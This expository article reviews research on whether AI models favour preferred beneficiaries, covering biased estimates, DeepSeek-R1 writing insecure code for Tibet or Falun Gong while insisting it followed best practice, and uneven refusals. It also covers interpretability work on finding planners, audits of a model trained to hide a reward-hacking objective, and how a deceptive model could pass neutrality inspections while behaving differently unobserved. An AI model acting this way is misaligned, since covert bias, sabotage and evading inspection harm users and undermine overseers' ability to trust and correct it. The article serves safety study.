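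Most of the models more often chose the activities they had rated highly. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it was 0.82. Betley and colleagues then gave the models a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second. A model could use this to make a fair choice, for instance by deciding in advance that an even last digit meant the first activity. GPT-5.5 looked at the clock every time, but the correlation fell only to 0.53. It often decided what the digits would mean after seeing them. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation was 0.14, perhaps because choosing the first option on heads is such a familiar rule that the model rarely departed from it.

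Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in this test when they reasoned at maximum length. The models may also have been choosing what they thought was best for the friends. Their own preferences mostly predicted the choices better than their ratings of how good each activity would be for the user, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule this out.

In another test, coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four models, so a fair judge would choose each label 25 per cent of the time. On questions about mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers labelled as Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, 37 per cent of the time and those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o 26 per cent of the time. OpenAI's Codex treated these two labels equally on the proofs but favoured GPT-4o on general questions.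 Both agents also favoured the labels of more capable models, which is more likely a shortcut for judging quality than loyalty.

When Betley and colleagues told the agents to load only the questions and the answers, the bias disappeared. A less strict instruction, to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment, worked for Claude Code but not for Codex. A model without information about who benefits can't favour anybody, so hiding this information is a simple remedy when the task doesn't require it, but not when a donor wants to compare two named charities.

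### The quality of finished work

Preferences had much less influence on how well the models did their work. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no reading-comprehension questions. The user promised to donate a $1,000 prize to one of the 72 entities if the answer was correct. Two of the five models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and the other two showed no clear relationship. Slama and colleagues note in a revised abstract that the differences in the first two models' accuracy were under 1 percentage point. A difference that small would cost a less-preferred entity under $10 per prize on average.

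The models were also tested on harder tasks, in which they used tools to research questions or solve computer-security puzzles. Each model worked on behalf of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of the size found in the reading test. Each model made 400 attempts at the security puzzles for each group. If it solved about 80 per cent of them, and if the attempts were independent, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points and would often miss smaller ones.

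Zhou and Ackerman's test could detect smaller effects in writing. Their models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The test compared 8,400 pairs of entries. In each pair, one entry was written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, chose the better entry by majority vote.

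| Comparison | Entry counted as the winner | Win rate, without ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct appeal for effort or no appeal | Direct appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

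The win rate in the first row is close to the 50 per cent expected if a model's preferences had no effect on its writing. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. A direct appeal for effort made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome made them less than 2 words longer.

Zhou and Ackerman considered several reasons why they might have missed an effect. The stakes might have been too low to affect the models' performance, but larger differences in utility didn't lead to higher win rates, and even saving 1,000 lives made no difference. The models might also have needed time to think about the stakes. Letting them reason before writing didn't change the result, although Zhou and Ackerman tried this only with essays.

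The confidence interval is still compatible with a small effect. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning entry was, so it can't go directly into Hubinger's formula.

### Code for Tibet and Falun Gong

The harmful causes in the table are one exception to the general pattern, and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported another. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers asked it to complete 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase about who the code was for. Without that phrase, 19 per cent of the code had security flaws (the figure for a Western open model was 16 per cent, according to Lawfare). When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent.

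This is an increase of 8 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of phrases 250 times each. Even if the true rate were 19 per cent for every combination, the highest of the 121 results would typically be about 25 per cent by chance, so the Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it first appears. The more convincing evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which the Chinese government considers sensitive, all led to significantly less secure code.

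CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage anyone's code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this could have given the model negative associations with certain groups. Those associations might then have affected tasks unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike said it didn't have enough information to settle the question.

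DeepSeek V3.2, a later model from the same company, was one of the seven in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, and it didn't reliably do better work for outcomes it preferred. The two results are compatible because Zhou and Ackerman compared outcomes that a model liked more or less, while CrowdStrike named groups that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to help at all.

### Giving up and refusing

A model can also help one beneficiary less by giving up sooner. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient. The payment tool always returned an error, often with advice to try again, and the researchers counted how many times each model tried before stopping. They also asked each model how much it would like a donation to each recipient.

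The number of attempts rose with the model's preference for the recipient. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But there were only about 16 recipients for each model, so an observed correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.75.

No money moved in this experiment, so persistence made no difference to the recipients. Persistence could matter a great deal with an unreliable tool. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, an agent that gave up after 3 attempts would complete 27 per cent of its payments, and one that made up to 10 attempts would complete 65 per cent. If an agent treated one recipient each way, their completion rates would have a spread of 0.19. Neither recipient would know why their rates differed, because giving up after several errors looks reasonable in any single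 case.

A refusal gives the user the same result as the no-op. In the donation test, all five models in Slama and colleagues' study refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Results were mixed in the reading test, where one model refused more often for entities it ranked low and another for entities it ranked high.

Refusals leave researchers with no advice or code to compare. Slama and colleagues worded their prompts to discourage refusals and repeated each question up to 100 times until they got a usable answer. Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals before comparing the writing. These methods make sense for judging the quality of the work, but they can hide most of the difference in how much help people get.

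DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. If the code it did write was as secure as usual, and it never refused when nobody was named, then 81 per cent of ordinary requests would produce secure code, compared with 0.55 × 0.81 = 45 per cent of requests for Falun Gong. This gap of 36 percentage points would be more than four times as large as the one for Tibet, but it would not appear in an analysis that left out refusals.

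### Why judgement shifts more easily than workmanship

The models' preferences mostly affected their results when the task left them some discretion. Nobody can say exactly how many spots the world's giraffes have, which papers a job-seeker should read, or how often an agent should retry a failed payment, so a model can favour one side by choosing the defensible answer that helps it, without doing anything clearly wrong. But a good essay or a correct answer is the same whoever receives the prize, so a model could favour one side only by doing worse work than it normally does.

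The tests also differ in how easily they detect a bias. In the bet, a small change in the estimate can move it across the threshold, while a small change in an essay may not affect the judges' verdict. This difference probably exaggerates the contrast between estimates and finished work, but it can't explain the whole contrast, since the same judges easily noticed the effect of asking for more effort.

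Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the small effects on performance. One is that helpfulness training may override the models' preferences when a task is clearly meant to help a user. The other is that the preferences may be only associations from the training data, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to affect much else. The first explanation is more worrying, because the preferences might then reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less helpfulness training. The experiments don't show which is right.

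Neither explanation accounts for the results for harmful causes or for DeepSeek-R1's code. In both cases, the model had probably learned to avoid helping the beneficiary. Training a model to refuse may also make its work worse when it doesn't refuse, which would explain both results, but none of these studies tested this directly.

A test may find no bias because the model had no preference to act on. GPT models didn't favour OpenAI in the question about the AI bubble, but they may have no preference about how well OpenAI does. If so, the result is little evidence of what they would do when they did have one. Zhou and Ackerman's result is more informative here because they measured the preferences first, although a model might also have doubted that the sponsor existed.

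Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Betley and colleagues found less bias in the bet, on average, when they told the models it was an evaluation. The instructions Anthropic gives Claude in its app also often reduced the bias greatly, so everyday users may see less of it than the main results suggest.

Zhou and Ackerman's results can't show which company's models are the most neutral. They developed most of the tests on Claude models and chose these tests partly because those models showed a bias. Other tests might have found more bias in GPT or Gemini. Newer models were generally less biased than older ones. But Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost, so their finding about finished work may not apply to those.

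### When unequal help is intended

Developers want their models to treat some requests differently. All three models in the payment experiment refused to send money to a "Hamas-linked Charity", which few people would call a defect. A test of the whole model can't show whether a refusal came from the objective or the planner, so the tester has to decide beforehand which differences are acceptable.

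Anthropic has published a constitution that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Betley and colleagues point out that under this constitution, Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when it helps users, so its bias towards Anthropic is a fault by the company's own standard. They also suggest that such faults might arise from training models to put certain values above a user's instructions when a request is harmful. A model may then do the same where nobody wanted it to, such as when estimating the number of spots on giraffes.

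How a model withholds help also matters. An open refusal leaves the user no worse off than the no-op, and the user knows to look elsewhere, but poor work that seems good can be worse than nothing. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for payment software for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote code with serious security flaws and insisted that the code followed best practice. A client who trusted and used the code could lose money, making the gain negative. For the same reason, probably no developer intended the weaker entries that Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote for harmful causes. A developer who doesn't want a model to help a cause would presumably want it to decline.

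Paired prompts can also show whether a model applies an acceptable rule evenly. In the payment experiment, GPT-5.5 refused to send money to the "Trump Campaign" and the "Democratic Party Campaign Fund" in 47 of 50 attempts each. If OpenAI wanted the model to stay out of American elections, this is a good result. But GPT-5.5 refused to pay the "Chinese Communist Party" in only 16 of 50 attempts, so it wasn't following a general rule against funding political parties.

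## Looking inside a trained model for a planner and its objective

GPT-5.5's uneven refusals might come from an objective that OpenAI trained into it or from the way it plans, and the refusals alone don't show which. A tester with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could look for the cause directly. Hubinger's plan in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* depends on this being possible, because the overseer has to check the planner and the objective separately.

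This is easy when an engineer has written the planner by hand. Suppose the corridor robot's software contains a function that searches for routes and a line that sets the destination to the 2-step mark. The engineer can find the function, change the 2 to an 8, see that the robot now walks to the farthest mark, and confirm that only the function's answer reaches the motors. An inspector of a trained model would have to show the same three things:

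- The planner is a part that one can separate from the rest of the model.
- The planner's objective is in an identifiable place, and replacing it changes what the planner pursues.
- Nothing else steers the model's behaviour.

A trained model has millions or billions of weights and no labelled functions. For each input, it calculates a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent and how they lead to the output.

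### Is the planner a separate part?

Hubinger argues for separation on the grounds that one can describe a decision procedure without mentioning any particular objective. For example, a procedure might use a world model to predict which action will produce the most value, then take that action. This description fits both a system that makes paperclips and one that improves public health. He also wanted training to encourage this separation.

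Rohin Shah commented that he doubted optimization and objectives would separate cleanly, and called this his main disagreement with the idea. Another commenter's reason for doubt was that a model with one objective needs to learn only what matters for that objective, so the part that looks neutral may be incomplete for any other. MuZero's world model, which learns from the rewards of a single game, fits this description.

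Shah was also unsure whether neutrality means anything apart from the agent's environment. An inspector who found the 4-step cap in the corridor planner couldn't say whom it disadvantages without knowing where the marks are. The inspector could still conclude that the planner serves every owner whose mark is within 4 steps, and somebody who knew the building could use that to work out the score.

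### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed in 2022 that developers should look for a model's search process and give it a new goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he complained that people kept devising overcomplicated alignment schemes and then adding that good interpretability tools would make them work better. With tools that good, he thought, developers could do something simpler. *The pointer resolution problem*, a later forum post, lists the steps:

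1. Find the model's internal concept of whatever it ought to pursue, such as human values or the user's intention.
2. Find its general search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that this concept becomes its target.

The post warns that the concepts may exist in the model but be very fuzzy.

Successful retargeting would show that the planner is separable and its objective replaceable. It would also let testers control f directly, so they could write one objective after another into the model, measure the gains, and calculate Hubinger's score for the search process alone.

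The proposal assumes that the model has a search process that works for many goals. Shah agreed that the proposal was a useful baseline, but thought this assumption would probably be false for the systems people care about. He also preferred schemes that still help when the tools are poor. For example, if two AI systems debate in front of a judge, one could point to active neurons as evidence that the other is thinking about making pathogens. This requires much less than a complete map of the other system's search.

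One commenter illustrated the difficulty with Stockfish, a chess program. Its search would work for many goals, but much of its speed comes from specialised rules and endgame tables that only help it win. If somebody retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but those shortcuts would be useless. The commenter concluded that retargeting without a loss of skill requires something like the strategy-stealing assumption, because equally good shortcuts would have to exist for the new goal. A planner can therefore be fully separable from its objective and still serve some goals better than others.

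Wentworth expected trained systems to contain general methods for producing shortcuts for each new goal. He also expected some shortcuts to be specific to an environment rather than a goal. For example, knowing that a passage is blocked helps with any goal whose route would go through it. But a search process that invents its own subgoals is harder to inspect than one that only compares routes, and one commenter was unsure whether retargeting would work on the part that formulates subgoals.

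### A maze network with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues came closest to replacing a trained network's objective by hand, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Their network was trained in simulated mazes to find cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

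In about 5,000 mazes that required a choice, the researchers predicted what the network would choose from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The network seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. Copying those 11 channels from one maze into another changed the network's most likely move at the decision point in 40 per cent of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations in the 128 channels to a high value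 often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the cheese.

To measure their control over the network, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the network was to take each step on the direct path to a chosen square. Across all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

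The experiment therefore located one objective and partly replaced it, but it didn't identify a separate planner. The network was also drawn to the corner, so the cheese wasn't the only thing that steered it. Squares far from the route to the corner were harder to target. If three owners had used these edits to send the network to their marks, it would probably have reached the mark farthest from that route least reliably.

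### A chess network that looks ahead

Researchers have found better evidence of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search program that engineers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network picks a move in a single pass through its 15 layers, which it might do just by recognising patterns on the board.

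The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. Each solution began with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. They then used activation patching, which means running a network on two slightly different inputs and copying some activations from one run into the other. If this changes the output, the copied activations must contain information the network uses.

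The activations for the square where the player's second move would land were unusually important for choosing the first move. Patching that square in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to a fall in the correct move's probability from 50 per cent to 13. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to about 37.

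A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from activations, identified the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines of play.

The network looks ahead, and this affects which move it chooses, but nobody has isolated a planner that one could remove and give another goal. Jenner and colleagues found 78 components whose connections between squares resemble the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. They are spread through all the layers and seem to help the network work out the consequences of future moves, so the search and the world model are intertwined. The experiments also didn't locate or replace the objective of winning.

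### When the plan is right and the move is wrong

Even in this network, look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the correct move but the final output was different. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working.

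The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play. They tested this by changing activations in a late layer so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

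The preference probably arose because safe play usually worked in the positions the network trained on, and it carried over to positions where a sacrifice wins. It didn't come directly from the training objective. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of the separate search program, and on these puzzles that program would have given the correct move 93.1 per cent of the weight on average.

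An inspector who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong output for each of these puzzles. To show that nothing but the planner steers a model, an inspector has to understand the planner, follow its plan to the output, and check for anything that can override it.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into the wrong corner is stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in world model or search procedure.

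The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The agent built these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and often replaced a path that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before acting, its plans improved.

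The researchers then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. It normally took the shorter way. They changed its activations to represent the longer way and counted how often it solved the level by that route:

| Layer edited | Longer walk | Longer walk, random edit | Longer push | Longer push, random edit |
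|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent evidently uses these plans. But the edits changed its route and not its objective, since it still put boxes on targets. In the corridor, this would be like making the robot take a detour to the same mark.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same type builds its plans. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as storing paths. When they stopped these channels from carrying information from one moment to the next, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

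The procedure is visible in the weights:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. Certain weights extend each path by a square at a time, in the direction of travel or backwards from the target.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths for a box conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

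The researchers also used this knowledge to help the agent plan on larger boards. It had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it could maintain longer paths and solved a 40 by 40 level. This is similar to finding the cap in the corridor planner and raising it.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained model that runs its own search for ways to achieve an internal objective. This is the strongest evidence so far that a trained network can contain an identifiable planner. Taufeeque's team found similar mechanisms in four other networks that it trained separately.

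However, the planner isn't cleanly separated from the agent's preferences. Training penalised the agent for every step, but the channels that store paths don't record a path's length. The agent prefers short paths because they connect a box to a target before longer ones can form. An engineer would have to change the planner to remove this preference, because it isn't stored in a separate objective. The planner's weights also predict where each move leads, so they contain part of the world model.

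The network also has a rule for breaking ties. In one level with two equally short routes, the weights slightly favoured going down over going right. The researchers could read this rule from the weights, whereas a tester who could only observe the agent's behaviour would have to repeat tasks with the routes swapped to discover it.

Shah's doubt seems justified for this network. That doesn't refute Hubinger's proposal, because nobody had trained the network to keep its parts separate. The inspection was also incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels and so couldn't rule out that something else affects the agent's behaviour.

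### Planning ahead in language models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They can write out a plan before acting on it, but researchers have also looked for planning that never appears in the text. This matters for inspection because a model's written reasoning can mislead, as it did when Claude wrote that it was ignoring the bet about giraffes.

A model isn't necessarily planning just because a probe can predict what it will write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could easily predict the model's later output, although counting doesn't require a plan. They call something a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular word later and also shapes the words that lead up to it.

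In one of their tests, models had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" will follow it. Of the Qwen-3 models they studied, those with at least 14 billion weights consistently got this right, while the smallest always wrote "a". The successful models represented "accountant" before writing the article. Suppressing that representation made "an" less likely, and strengthening it in models that had failed made "an" more likely.

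Planning over longer distances was rarer. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before starting a line of verse and built the line to suit it. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often had a rhyme ready in advance but rarely shaped the rest of the line around it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested models on generating random samples and found that signs of planning faded quickly for tokens further ahead.

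*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models use the rhyme information that a probe can find at the end of a couplet's first line. In the largest models from three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the completed couplets then used the new rhyme, although this figure comes from only five pairs of lines. In the other models, the replacement had almost no effect, because they still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

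Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five components that copy the rhyme to the line break. They had therefore located and replaced a target, but it was only a rhyme a few words ahead. The objective that matters for neutrality is what the user wants the whole answer to achieve. None of these experiments found a separate planner that could take such an objective as its input, and none ruled out other influences on the text.

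### Searching for an objective somebody has hidden

Auditors may be able to find a hidden objective without first isolating a planner. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it hadn't been trained to exploit, so it seemed to have acquired a general objective of scoring well with reward models. It didn't reveal this objective when asked.

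Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, their success doesn't show how much each contributed. This matters for a neutrality check because an outside tester might get a model's weights but not its training data.

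*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using an AI agent to audit 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated a variety of prompts. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from examples were much harder to audit than models that had learned it from documents describing it.

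These audits give some reason to think that auditors can find objectives that affect much of what a model does. They are weaker evidence that auditors could find a planner's slight preference between equally good plans, which might affect the responses to only a few prompts and leave only a faint trace in the activations. Finding one hidden objective also doesn't rule out others. In an experiment, the researchers know when the auditors have found everything that was planted, but an auditor of a real model has no list to check against.

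### Why no checker works for every program

Even with better tools, no checker could decide correctly for every possible program whether it serves all objectives equally. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which applies to any property that some programs have and others don't, as long as the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written.

The corridor example shows why. Suppose a checker could tell, for any planner, whether it gets the robot to all three marks. For any program P, we can write a planner that finds the two nearer marks as usual but, when given the objective for the farthest mark, first runs P and returns the route only after P finishes. We assume that the robot's clock starts when the planner answers.

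The planner serves all three owners if P eventually finishes, but if P runs forever, the owner of the farthest mark waits forever. So the checker's answer about the planner would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist.

The theorem rules out a checker for all programs, but developers don't need one because they can write a planner in a form that makes a proof easy. For example, a planner could compare all 6,561 plans that last 8 moments and return the one with the highest value for the objective it receives. It always finishes because the list of plans is finite, and it returns the best plan of that length for any objective because it compares them all. If its world model is accurate and no owner cares about anything later than 8 moments, every owner with something to gain gets a normalised gain of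 1, so the spread is zero.

A checker can also reject any planner it can't verify as neutral. It would then reject some neutral planners but never approve a biased one. Hubinger's idea of rewarding models for being easy to inspect relies on the same approach, since verification then depends on how clear the model is and not only on the inspector's skill.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking a neural network that passes an input of limited length through a fixed number of layers, because the network always finishes and a tester could in principle try every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to test. A proof would have to use the network's structure, which researchers don't fully understand even for the Sokoban agent. Theoretical work also suggests that a model could contain hidden behaviour that no efficient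 inspection would find.

### Models that game the measurement

A commenter on *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* suggested that a deceptive model could produce whatever output gives it a good neutrality score, then behave differently when it detected that nobody was measuring. If so, a good score would provide little assurance about how the model behaves in use.

Hubinger replied that the score concerns the algorithm a model runs internally, not its output. Suppose the corridor planner searches without limit during tests but only 4 steps ahead on ordinary errands. A score calculated from its behaviour in tests will be wrong, but someone who reads the program will find the instruction that switches between the two searches.

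But Hubinger accepted that such trickery is still possible unless the model is myopic, meaning that its objective covers only the immediate results of its actions. A model with a longer-term objective has an incentive to pass an inspection, since passing may let it pursue that objective afterwards. If training also rewards it for being easy to inspect, it could present a simple, neutral-looking planner to the overseer while something else determined its actions. A myopic model would gain nothing from this, so Hubinger considered a guarantee of myopia important.

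This guarantee is a claim about what goes on inside a model, so someone would have to verify it too. Elsewhere, Hubinger argued that checking a finished model for deception is too late. He wanted overseers to watch for the loss of myopia during training, because a model must stop being myopic before it can become deceptive. They would then be inspecting the model while it still had no reason to hide anything. None of the interpretability studies described above provides a test for the loss of myopia.

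It is also hard to say how myopic a useful planner can be. The corridor robot has to value a reward that arrives after 8 steps, or it will never set off for the farthest mark. The guarantee would therefore have to allow the model to value outcomes during its current errand but not later ones. That boundary is fairly clear for an errand that takes a few minutes, but much less clear for an AI that manages a company for years, because passing this month's inspection would be part of the job.
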